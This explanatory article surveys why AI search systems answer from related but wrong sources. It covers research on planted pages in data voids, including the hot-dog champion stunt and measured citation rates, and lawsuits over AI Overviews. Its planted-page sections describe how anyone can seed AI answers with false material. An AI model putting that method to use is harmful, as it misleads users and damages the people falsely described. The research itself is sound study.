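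Rewording can also add a restriction. GPT-5.6 Luna limited its search for PayPal's chief executive to PayPal's own website, and then relied on an old article there. Rewording might also change the query's language, which may be one reason Hindi questions brought back English pages. If a system searches many times, each new query may drift from the question.

Outsiders can rarely see the queries, so they have difficulty measuring how often this happens. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, found that ChatGPT's interface did reveal detailed internal queries, and they reported this to OpenAI as a vulnerability because an attacker could use the information. If OpenAI hides the queries, researchers will also have more difficulty seeing where a search went wrong.

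A small follow-up test by Guerra and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that wording matters. In their main experiment, they published 56 web pages with made-up claims and asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. When the follow-up questions included two extra phrases from the page, the share of ChatGPT's responses that used or linked to the page rose from 28.6% to 39.3%. Gemini's share rose from 32.1% to 39.3%, and Sonar Pro's from 32.1% to 37.5%. There were only 56 questions per condition, so these rises amount to between three and six responses each.

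### Pages missing from the index

A search engine searches its index, a stored collection of information about pages, rather than the live web. A page enters the index only after a crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, has found it. Some publishers, including the BBC, block AI companies' crawlers. When the right page is missing from the index, the engine ranks the remaining pages as usual, and the results don't show that anything is missing.

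Guerra and colleagues made 15 of their pages public and open to crawlers but did not submit them to a search engine. None appeared in the 135 responses to questions about them. The researchers did submit another 21 pages on similarly new sites, and these appeared in 29% of responses. The pages were fictional, but a genuine notice on an obscure website could be just as hard to find.

New pages also take time to appear. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published articles and then questioned ten AI search services about their topics every day. Among the services that cited the articles, the first citation took from 24 hours to more than five days. During such a delay, an older page may be the nearest match to a question about a recent change. The researchers deleted every article after eleven days, but several services kept citing them until the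 experiment ended on day 15.

### Planted pages

Sometimes the right page does not exist. Researchers call a set of search terms with little or no matching content a data void. Anyone can supply the nearest match by publishing a page for those terms, and some people do so on purpose.

A planted page contains false information but may be about exactly what the user asked about, so it isn't always a neighbouring source in the strict sense. Still, the same search step returns both kinds of source, and in both cases the better reply would be that the search found no suitable source.

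Liu and colleagues tested this with an invented concept that had not appeared on the web before. They published articles about it on ordinary public platforms in April 2026, and eight of the ten services cited the articles within seven days. The articles contained distinctive phrases, so the researchers could also see when a service repeated their content. They did the same for an invented product and for an opinion on a subject people already discussed online.

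| Topic | Services that cited the articles | Responses with a citation | Responses with a planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only the responses a service gave from the day it first cited the articles. Across all 1,004 responses on the three topics that week, 17.5% included a citation. The pattern fits the idea that a planted page does best where it has no competition, but Liu and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because the topics also differed in other ways, including the kinds of questions asked.

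The result held for most topics in a further test. Of ten invented topics, nine appeared on at least one service, and 32.4% of the 2,100 responses cited the planted posts. The tenth never appeared, possibly because the services misread or reworded its name.

Guerra and colleagues obtained a similar figure with a single page per topic. Their planted material appeared in 31% of 504 responses. Of the 149 responses that cited or used it, 73.2% gave no warning that the source was doubtful. Asking in a sceptical tone made warnings more common but did not reliably keep the material out. One claim, tied to the heavily reported Epstein files, appeared in only one of nine responses (11.1%), which is at most a hint that existing coverage offers some protection.

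### The hot-dog champion

The best-known demonstration is from February 2026. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described posting an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Some of the chatbots noted at times that the article might be a joke.

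A Google spokesperson told Germain that the ranking systems behind the company's AI search features "keep results 99% spam-free" and that it was working to address attempts to game them. In *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, which the Miami Herald reprinted from the New York Times, Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said of such cases, "Most of these examples are unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do."

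Adriance has a point, since few people look for hot-dog-eating journalists, and Liu and colleagues' articles did much worse on a subject that already had coverage. But people also ask about new products and small businesses, which may have little other coverage. Liu and colleagues identified 13 companies that sell greater visibility in AI answers, so there seems to be a market for influencing realistic searches too.

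A false claim can also persist in search results because other pages already mention it. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalled that Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider had tried to take the title with an article about a rival contest, but the AI tool still named him. He thought this was probably because several other pages now mentioned his victory, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

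Google has since updated its spam policies and called the change a "clarification" of existing efforts, according to the BBC's *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026). Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that the policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, but a Cornell Tech paper he discusses explains why enforcement at the source is difficult.

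There are some signs of an effect on one common tactic, a company publishing a list of the best products with its own first. Lily Ray, the search specialist who had tipped Germain off, found that Google's AI Overviews now cite such lists 38% less, and that 83% of the AI answers that cite one leave out its publisher (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*).

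## Why does the model answer instead of saying the source does not match?

When a search returns a related but wrong page, the generator could compare it with the question and reply that the page is about something else. Researchers have studied why it often doesn't, mostly by giving models a fixed text to rule out a bad search as the cause.

### Near misses and unrelated passages

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly a passage without the answer draws a model into answering anyway. They gave a model one question and one such passage, and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain an answer. The distracting effect of a passage p for a question q is:

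DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

The score is 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model outputs NO-RESPONSE, so a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the model answers. The score doesn't show where the answer came from, and a model might ignore the instruction and use its memory. For this reason, the researchers use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question.

They then placed these passages next to the correct one, using questions from Natural Questions. They called a passage weak if it scored below 0.2 and hard if it scored above 0.8. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the seven models.

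| Passages supplied | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage only | 82.6% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Right passage and a weak distractor | 79.4% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Right passage and a hard distractor | 71.5% | 73.9% | 75.2% |

Across all seven, a hard distractor cost between 6 and 11 percentage points. The models also tended to agree on which passages were distracting.

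Better search can make this problem worse. Among passages without the answer, those ranked near the top had higher distraction scores, and adding a reranker raised the scores of the top few further. Amiraz and colleagues reason that a wrong passage reaches the top only when the search system wrongly rates it as relevant, and that such a passage is likely to mislead the generator too.

But a close topic isn't enough by itself. The researchers also had a language model write four types of distractor. One type resembles a neighbouring source. For "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", it gave the birth date of Lincoln's son Robert. On average, these passages had the lowest scores of the four types, while passages that offered a wrong answer only as a possibility had the highest.

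*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared unrelated documents with "hard negatives", texts that a language model wrote to fit the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 across eleven tests with no added text, 70.8 with a random document and 48.0 with a hard negative. Most models followed this pattern, but not on every test. On MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several news articles, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70.0 to 41.0 with a random document but only to 63.3 with a hard negative.

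Models may answer because they rely too much on shared words. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) proposes this explanation after finding that accuracy fell when one document in an otherwise adequate set was altered. A negated document has almost the same words as the original but the opposite meaning.

### True statements about the wrong thing

Unlike these tests, *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) separates true neighbouring sources from false sources. It uses 959 multiple-choice questions that include "Insufficient information" as an option. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. The researchers paired it with a true statement giving the wage on the same date in 2016, and with a false statement giving the 2016 figure as the one for 2015. Both statements support the same wrong answer, but only the true one is a neighbouring source.

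They tested six open models and looked only at questions that each model answered correctly with no text at all.

| Text supplied | Chose the wrong answer it supports | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| True statement about the wrong thing | 29.3% | 56.8% |
| False statement about the right thing | 75.4% | 18.0% |
| True statement about the wrong thing, plus the right statement | 0.9% | 98.8% |
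| False statement about the right thing, plus the right statement | 21.0% | 77.1% |

So the models often kept their correct answer when given a neighbouring source, but more than a quarter of the time they switched to an answer from that source. The average depends heavily on one model, OLMo-2-13B, which switched in 72.8% of cases. Without it, the average is 20.6%. The kind of neighbour may matter even more than the model. The rate ranged from 7.6% for one set of questions about places to 73.6% for questions about people or things that share a name, although all the shared-name questions came from a single source.

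These figures exclude questions the model can't answer from memory, which are mostly what people search for. The rate could well be higher for those questions, because the model has no remembered answer to use instead of the passage's.

The near-perfect result with the right statement present is also hard to reconcile with other work. Hard distractors lowered the scores of Amiraz and colleagues' models by at least 6 points even when the right passage was present, and Hu and colleagues saw a drop of about 15 points when they mixed near-miss pages with the right documents. The length and clarity of the texts probably explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues supplied single statements that explicitly named the year, place or person, while a web page may give its date once at the top, or not at all.

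Even with explicit statements, the models often missed the mismatch. In a separate test on 200 of the questions, Wang and colleagues asked whether the neighbouring statement applied to the question, and the models correctly said it did not in 62.4% of cases. Models chose the matching wrong answer 66.1% of the time when they had wrongly judged the statement applicable, and 20.3% of the time when they had correctly judged it inapplicable. Failing to see the mismatch seems to explain much of the error, but not all of it. The models judged and answered in separate requests, so a model may not have made the same judgement both times.

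### When is the retrieved text enough?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a judge can apply this definition without knowing the right answer. But the answer must address the question that was asked. A text that states only that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't sufficient for a question about where Bob was born. By the same logic, a 2023 annual report isn't sufficient for a question about 2024 revenue.

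The definition helps less when the question is vague. The question about Indian sailors did not specify a method of counting, so a judge could reasonably label the English shipping pages sufficient.

The judge is a language model that labels the context sufficient or insufficient for answering the question. The best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its instructions, matched human labels on 93% of 115 question-context pairs. The researchers made these pairs difficult, often by including text that mentioned the right person or thing without giving the answer.

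They then used the labels to sort models' answers on three sets of questions. When the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several facts, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than the others. The leading models still gave correct answers to 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Sometimes the models had the answer in memory, sometimes the text supplied a missing fact, and sometimes they guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question.

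A system that abstained whenever the label was "insufficient" would lose all those correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combine the label with the model's confidence. For open models, they sample 20 answers to a question and repeatedly ask the model whether its answer is correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would cost too much, they ask for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each, and keep the higher one. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several inputs into one probability, then combines the two signals:

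score = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = a + b × confidence + c × sufficient

"Sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the regression learns a, b and c from past answers. The system abstains if the score falls below a threshold that the developer chooses. As an invented example, suppose that a = −3, b = 4, c = 1.5 and the threshold is 0.6. An answer with confidence 0.8 scores 0.85 if the context is sufficient, so the system gives it. With insufficient context, the same confidence scores 0.55, and the system abstains. At confidence 0.95, the score is 0.69 even with insufficient context, so the system answers.

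Adding the label raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10% compared with confidence alone, depending on the model and questions. It didn't help in one case, Gemma 27B on Musique, a set of multi-step questions. The method is also weak against neighbouring sources, because if the judge misses the mismatch and the passage has made the model confident, both signals favour answering.

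### Does retrieved text make models less willing to abstain?

Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when given retrieved text. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but barely changed for GPT-4o, going from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop was desirable, because the text often contained the answer.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, removed this complication by using questions that neither the retrieved pages nor, as far as they could check, the models' memories could answer. The questions concerned Minecraft features that the game's wiki documented only after the researchers' collection of pages ended. Across 27 models, some tested in two modes, models said they lacked the answer to an average of 17.1% of these questions without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages.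 A passage can help to show that the answer is missing. When asked about copper horse armour, for example, Gemma 4 31B replied that its text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions.

More searching undid some of the benefit. The share fell to 46.4% when the models could request up to two more rounds of passages. Adding both query rewriting and reranking lowered the share for all 12 models tested with them, which fits Amiraz and colleagues' finding about rerankers. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then retrieved more text and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The researchers didn't count how many wrong answers were substitutions of this kind.

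Larger models were more accurate on answerable questions, but neither size nor release date had a significant association with admitting a gap.

### Following the text and doubting it

Developers often tell a model to answer only from the text it has been given, because this discourages it from making things up. But the model also has to reject text that doesn't apply, and this instruction doesn't make it good at that.

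Instructing a model to use only the supplied material and point out any gaps works well when the material doesn't contain the answer. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. With no guidance on how to use it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding the instruction cut these rates to 0% and 6%. This was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person.

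In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) found a similar but limited benefit in three small models. Setiawan gave the models five passages and told them to abstain if the information was not enough. When none of the passages contained the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the time, even though a search had ranked those passages highly for the question. Setiawan then replaced the right name in a correct passage with a wrong one, such as Anne Archer for the singer Tami Lynn, and put that passage among four without an answer. The models now answered 41.6% of the time, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. A related passage seems most likely to mislead a model when it contains something that looks like the answer.

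The altered passage was false, and nothing in it could have revealed the swap. A neighbouring source is easier to reject in principle, because the mismatch may be visible in the text. Wang and colleagues told their models to use only applicable text and otherwise abstain. When the text was a true statement about the wrong thing, this cut the rate of wrong answers that matched the text from 29.3% to 15.1%. Abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%, and correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, which is expected when models may not correct the text from memory. But accuracy also fell, from 98.7% to 91.3%, when the right statement was the only text. Unnecessary abstention varies between models, and *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that small ones such as Llama-3.1-8B tended to abstain too much even when they had enough information.

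### Trials of toasters and heroin

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested how far models will follow a text that conflicts with basic knowledge. They started with 203 questions comparing medical treatments, each with the clinical trials that answer it. To create the MedCounterFact dataset, they replaced the name of the treatment, in both the question and the trials, with a made-up word, a different real treatment, an everyday object such as a SIM card, or a toxic substance such as heroin.

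Nine models were asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment, and they could also answer "uncertain". They chose "uncertain" more often when they had no trials to read. When they could read the trials and the treatment had been replaced, they mostly gave the answer that had been correct for the original treatment. A prompt encouraging scepticism helped somewhat, but replacing the treatment still raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. Up to 80% of the written reasoning about toxic substances showed no sign that anything was wrong.

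One objection is that the questions begin "Given these studies", so a model that summarises the studies is arguably doing what it was asked. Mo and colleagues don't claim to know when a model should follow evidence and when it should question it. The test also differs from retrieval substitution, because the question and the trials always name the same thing. It shows that models rarely use background knowledge to reject a text, but it doesn't test whether they overlook a difference between two names.

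The researchers also examined how one model, Qwen2.5-7B, represents the word "toaster". They trained a simple classifier to tell everyday objects from medical treatments using the model's internal representations. As the model read the altered trials, the classifier began to classify "toaster" as a treatment after about six mentions. This didn't happen when the researchers inserted "toaster" into random sentences from medical trials. The result suggests that a consistent text can temporarily change how a model represents a word, but the evidence is weak because they tested only one word in one model.

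### Do reasoning models resist better?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to check the question against the evidence. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether this helps when a question contains a false assumption. It used queries based on about 13,000 claims, ranging from neutral questions to demands for an article with citations supporting the claim. Turning on or increasing reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2–11 percentage points. On false claims alone, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 73.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 45.1% to 58.1% for GPT-OSS 20B. Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims.

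Their answers also became more decisive, so wrong answers were less likely to sound doubtful. Sathyanathan and colleagues read the reasoning behind 240 answers in which two models supported a false claim. In their reasoning, the models expressed uncertainty in 57% of these cases and used evidence selectively or distorted it in 43%. The models received only the query, so these results concern assumptions in the question rather than mismatched passages.

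When models have retrieved text, the evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps them admit a gap. In Thakur and colleagues' test, reasoning raised the rate at which Qwen3 8B admitted a gap from 35.0% to 63.4%, but lowered it for Qwen3.5 27B from 36.0% to 15.6%. Without retrieval, reasoning significantly lowered the rate for 8 of 13 models and raised it for none. The models often switched from admitting a gap to denying that the thing existed. Given passages about other armour, Qwen3 32B reasoned and then replied that copper horse armour, which gives four armour points, was not a recognised item and would give no protection. It added, "If you meant golden horse armor, it provides 7 armor points."

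Longer reasoning doesn't clearly help either. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as models used more reasoning on questions with distractors. Harder questions may lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the length may not be the cause. Setiawan asked the small models to reason about whether the passages were sufficient, but this made little difference.

### How the wording hides the gap

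When a model answers a user's question from a neighbouring source, its wording can hide the mismatch in at least three ways. The examples use an invented brand of kettle.

| What the answer does | Question | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the source in the question's terms | How long is the warranty on the Kelmo 3? | The Kelmo 2 has a two-year warranty. | The Kelmo 3 has a two-year warranty. |
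| Drops a qualifier | How long is the warranty on Kelmo kettles in Canada? | In Europe, Kelmo kettles have a two-year warranty. | Kelmo kettles have a two-year warranty. |
| Infers from a class to a member | How long is the warranty on the Kelmo 3? | Kelmo appliances generally have a two-year warranty. | As a Kelmo appliance, the Kelmo 3 has a two-year warranty. |

In each case, the source contains "two-year warranty", so a quick look at the citation may reassure the reader. A short reply such as "Two years" can also reassure the reader without any rewording, because the reader fills in the product and the country from the question.

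Dropped qualifiers are the best measured of these. After Mohammadi told the models to stay within their material, most of the remaining errors were answers stronger than the text. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5", about an English test, became a statement that the required score was 6.5. One judge model flagged an added or strengthened claim in 2% of covered parts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8% for Llama. A stronger judge flagged 17% and 19% for the same answers. Mohammadi also found these cases hard to label by hand, so the true rate is uncertain.

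There are examples of inference from a class but no clear rate. Mohammadi's cases included deliberate traps. In one, the material said that a visa holder pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but it didn't say what the payment covers. The trap is to conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family. Thakur and colleagues kept some Minecraft questions that a model could answer by assuming that new copper tools work like older iron ones. They count such a guess as a failure to abstain, even if it is right, because nothing available to the model establishes it.

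Mo and colleagues classified cases in which a model's reasoning reinterpreted an odd treatment to make it plausible. One model suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. This made sense of a strange term but did not carry a fact from one product or person to another. None of these studies measures how often models restate a neighbouring source in the question's terms. MisleadQA comes close, but its models answered by choosing a letter rather than writing a sentence.

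The final answer doesn't show whether the model missed the mismatch or noticed it and answered anyway. The model's written reasoning gives some clues, but it may leave out things that influenced the answer.

### When a neighbouring source is a fair answer

Sometimes the neighbouring source is the best one available. If no page gives the warranty for the Kelmo 3, a reader may still want to know about the Kelmo 2. The model can answer, "I couldn't find the warranty for the Kelmo 3. The Kelmo 2 has a two-year warranty." This is not retrieval substitution, because the reader can see what the source covers and decide whether it is close enough.

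"Probably two years" would be inadequate because it expresses doubt without explaining why. Naming the neighbour is also not enough if the rest of the answer is wrong. Qwen3 32B's answer identified seven as the figure for golden armour, but it also included the unsupported claim that copper armour did not exist.

Many tests can't credit a model for giving a neighbouring fact and explaining how it differs from what was asked. Wang and colleagues' models had to choose one option, and Amiraz and colleagues' measure counts anything except NO-RESPONSE as a sign of distraction. In ordinary use, some of those models might have explained the difference.

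## What happens when accurate evidence concerns a different drug, case or person?

In an entity-attribution failure, a system takes true evidence about one drug, company or person and presents it as evidence about another. Caruzzo and colleagues measured this in medicine, and Magesh and colleagues found related errors in legal research tools. The most detailed accounts involving people and companies come from lawsuits against Google, though much of that detail remains alleged.

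### Drug Y's results under drug X's name

Suppose a doctor asks whether drug X helps against a certain cancer, and the search returns a trial of drug Y, a similar drug. Under the heading "Drug X", the model writes, "In a trial of 400 patients, tumours shrank in 38%." A program that checks the answer sentence by sentence will find the trial, the 400 patients and the 38% in the retrieved text. The sentence is accurate, but the heading attributes the result to the wrong drug. If the model writes "drug X" in the sentence itself, a strict comparison should catch the error, but a looser one may miss it because everything else matches.

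Caruzzo and colleagues report that a clinical answer can contain this error, which they call deceptive grounding, and still pass every automated check, with no detected hallucinations, near-perfect faithfulness to the retrieved text, and real citations. They tested 13 models on a factorial benchmark, which varies several conditions in combination. Under the hardest conditions, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87% across models. Models with extra medical or biomedical training reached 86.7%, so one of them probably had the highest rate. The researchers conclude that specialising in medicine makes the failure worse.

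The researchers also ran an ablation, a test that removes one ingredient to see what depends on it. When they took the evidence about specific drugs out of the retrieved documents, misattribution disappeared, and all the remaining failures were inventions. Misattribution had to disappear almost by definition, because a model can't borrow drug Y's results from documents that don't contain them. The inventions are more informative, because they show that the models that still failed made up results instead of abstaining when they had none to borrow. The researchers infer that the same trigger causes both errors.

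Filtering out pages about other drugs would prevent misattribution but might leave invented results in its place. Those would be easier to catch, since no retrieved document would support them. Caruzzo and colleagues don't report in their abstract how many failures remained after the ablation, so we can't tell from it whether filtering would also reduce the total number of errors.

The abstract also omits the names of the 13 models, the conditions that the benchmark varied, the number of questions, and whether the researchers compared each medical model with the general model it was built from. Without that comparison, readers can't rule out that a medical model does worse because it is smaller or older, rather than because of its medical training.

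### Worst-case rates and a deployed system

Caruzzo and colleagues also used 740 drug-disease pairs to check a RAG system already in use. They found deceptive grounding in 7.8%, or about 58 pairs if each counts once. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs.

It would be a mistake to set the 7.8% beside the 87% and conclude that the deployed system is eleven times safer than the worst model. The benchmark's peak rates come from conditions designed to cause the failure, while the deployed rate averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that one query in ten is as hard as the benchmark's worst conditions, and that a model fails on 60% of those queries and 2% of the rest. Its overall rate is:

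0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2% = 7.8%

A much better model, which fails on 15.6% of hard queries and never on easy ones, would have the same overall rate if half of all queries were hard. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how a system behaves when the search returns evidence about a similar but wrong subject. Nor can anyone work out from the 87% how often a doctor would meet the error. The deployed system may also use a model outside the thirteen, and the 740 pairs may not match what its users ask about.

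Chance alone could move the 7.8% by about two percentage points either way. The 13.6% must be more uncertain because it is based only on the pairs that involved recent drugs, but how much more depends on the number of those pairs.

A higher rate for new drugs is plausible. Few papers exist about a drug in its first years, so a search is more likely to return trials of older drugs for the same disease. The model may also have learned little about the new drug in training, so it is less likely to detect the mismatch. These explanations are guesses, but if they are right, the error may be most common for the drugs that doctors have most reason to look up.

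Most medical benchmarks would not reveal any of this. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) notes that existing medical RAG benchmarks report overall accuracy without checking whether the retrieved text states the answer. A model that answers correctly from memory after a bad search therefore gets full marks. The same paper notes that a model may have learned what a popular drug treats but not who must avoid it. A page about the right drug can therefore still be a neighbouring source, for instance if it covers the drug's benefits but the question is about its dangers.

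*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim et al., 2025), a large expert evaluation, also calls for testing the separate stages of a system. Patients may be at more risk than doctors because they are less likely to recognise that a trial concerned another medicine. *Position* (Wong, Ali et al., 2025) argues more broadly that medical answers can mislead patients even when the content is literally accurate and comes from the source documents.

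### The wrong case or the wrong court

A real, correctly summarised judgment may have no force where the client lives, or a later court may have overruled it. *Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh and colleagues, tested how well commercial legal research tools handle these problems. In spring 2024, the researchers put 202 questions to three tools that search legal databases before answering. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not choose ones they already knew the tools got wrong. Seventy of the questions depended on a particular jurisdiction or time, such as whether disability law in the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court region, requires employers to help with a difficult commute.

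The researchers graded the answers by hand and labeled only the correct ones for their sourcing. A correct answer was grounded if relevant legal documents supported its key claims, ungrounded if those claims had no citation, and misgrounded if the cited source did not apply or the answer misread it.

Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it follows the documents the model received, even if those documents were the wrong ones. Magesh and colleagues deliberately depart from this usage, and call an answer misgrounded if the tool retrieves a judgment from the wrong jurisdiction and reports it accurately.

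They count an answer as hallucinated if it is either incorrect or misgrounded. An answer that is wrong because it relies on a neighbouring source counts as incorrect, so a separate count of misgrounded answers would still leave out many of the most harmful substitutions. In the table, "Incomplete" covers refusals and correct answers without citations.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
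|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated close to half the time, compared with about a fifth of the time for Lexis+ AI.

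The researchers also looked for causes by comparing each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool listed. Some answers relied on legal authority that did not apply, because it came from the wrong court, jurisdiction or statute or was no longer good law. This contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, 23% of Westlaw's and 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's. Given the hallucination rates in the table, that is roughly 6–8% of all answers for each tool. Westlaw's much higher overall rate came mostly from reasoning errors, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers, compared with 28% of Lexis+ AI's.

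These shares overlap because one answer can have several causes. The companies also don't reveal which excerpts the model received. When an answer includes an inapplicable case, the excerpt may have lacked the detail needed to rule it out, or the model may have received that detail and failed to use it.

### Similar terms and similar names

Some errors that Magesh and colleagues describe are plain substitutions. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. For a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, it cited a case about deadlines in the tax court. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the real issue was negligence.

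The researchers also asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which Luther was the plaintiff and a Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion. The researchers think the shared name and the many uses of "judge" in the text made the case look similar to the query. LexisNexis then promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and this citation met the company's narrow standard because the link led to a real case.

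The neighbour can even be inside the right document. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' ownership of content they made in the game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. In another answer, the tool correctly stated the ruling of a three-judge panel but credited it to the larger group of judges on the same court who had overruled it. Both rulings belong to the same case, so a check that compares only case names would miss the error.

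A model can also take an outdated rule from a case that is still valid. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws using *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned. But the passage Lexis+ AI relied on summarised an earlier case, *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. LexisNexis's symbol marked *Reynolds* as good law, which could reassure a lawyer who checked only the cited case.

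The study is now out of date as a guide to these products. The tests ended in May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the researchers finished testing the first. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't estimate how often lawyers met errors in daily work. The grading was fairly consistent. A fourth person, using only the written criteria, graded a sample of 48 answers and gave the same final label as the first three graders in 85.4% of them.

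### A lawsuit against other solar companies

Wolf River Electric installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024, its employees found that Google's AI Overview was showing searchers a claim that the state's Attorney General was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the state had never sued Wolf River, and former customers told the company they had backed out after finding such claims on Google.

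Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025. Its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), describes each of the four sources listed with the overview. No court has ruled on the company's descriptions.

| Source | What it contained, according to Wolf River |
|---|---|
| Attorney General's notice, April 2022 | A lawsuit against ten solar-related parties, with no mention of Wolf River |
| KROC News article, April 2022 | The companies and lenders in that lawsuit, with no mention of Wolf River |
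| Star Tribune article on hidden solar fees | Nothing about the Attorney General suing Wolf River |
| Review on Angie's List | Nothing about a lawsuit by the Attorney General, or about hidden fees |

The lawsuit and many of the details in the overview were real. KROC named the solar companies as Brio Energy, Bello Solar Energy, Avolta Power and Sunny Solar Utah. The overview appears to have combined their legal trouble with pages about solar customers' complaints and attributed the result to Wolf River. Two of its sections also cited a Better Business Bureau review of Wolf River, so at least some of the material was about the right company.

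Unlike the invented trial of drug Y, this error was visible in the sentence. Anyone who searched the Attorney General's notice for Wolf River's name would not have found it. But a reader who saw a government notice among the sources could easily have assumed that it supported the claim.

The search terms probably contributed. The search in the complaint was "wolf river electric lawsuit", which Google's autocomplete was suggesting to people who typed the company's name. A search engine can't return a government lawsuit against Wolf River if there isn't one, so the nearest match is a lawsuit against similar companies in the same state. Another suggested phrase ended in "Minnesota settlement", and the overview for that search listed Wolf River, which does not lend money, among solar lenders that the state had sued.

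The company said in a letter to Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and it later estimated its total damages at $110–210 million. It blames the overview for the loss of a $150,000 contract, which the customer cancelled even after the chief executive had explained that the claims were false. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but on 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state court because Google had missed the deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether Google is liable.

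### False criminal records

James Keene is an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative. The Apple TV series *Black Bird* dramatises his story. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia". He says the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. He also alleges that an overview in June 2026 placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina.

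The system may have confused Keene with Larry Hall, the convicted kidnapper in *Black Bird*, who is serving a life sentence. Pages about Keene probably discuss Hall too, so the model could have attributed Hall's sentence to Keene even if the search found the right page, and better ranking would not prevent that error.

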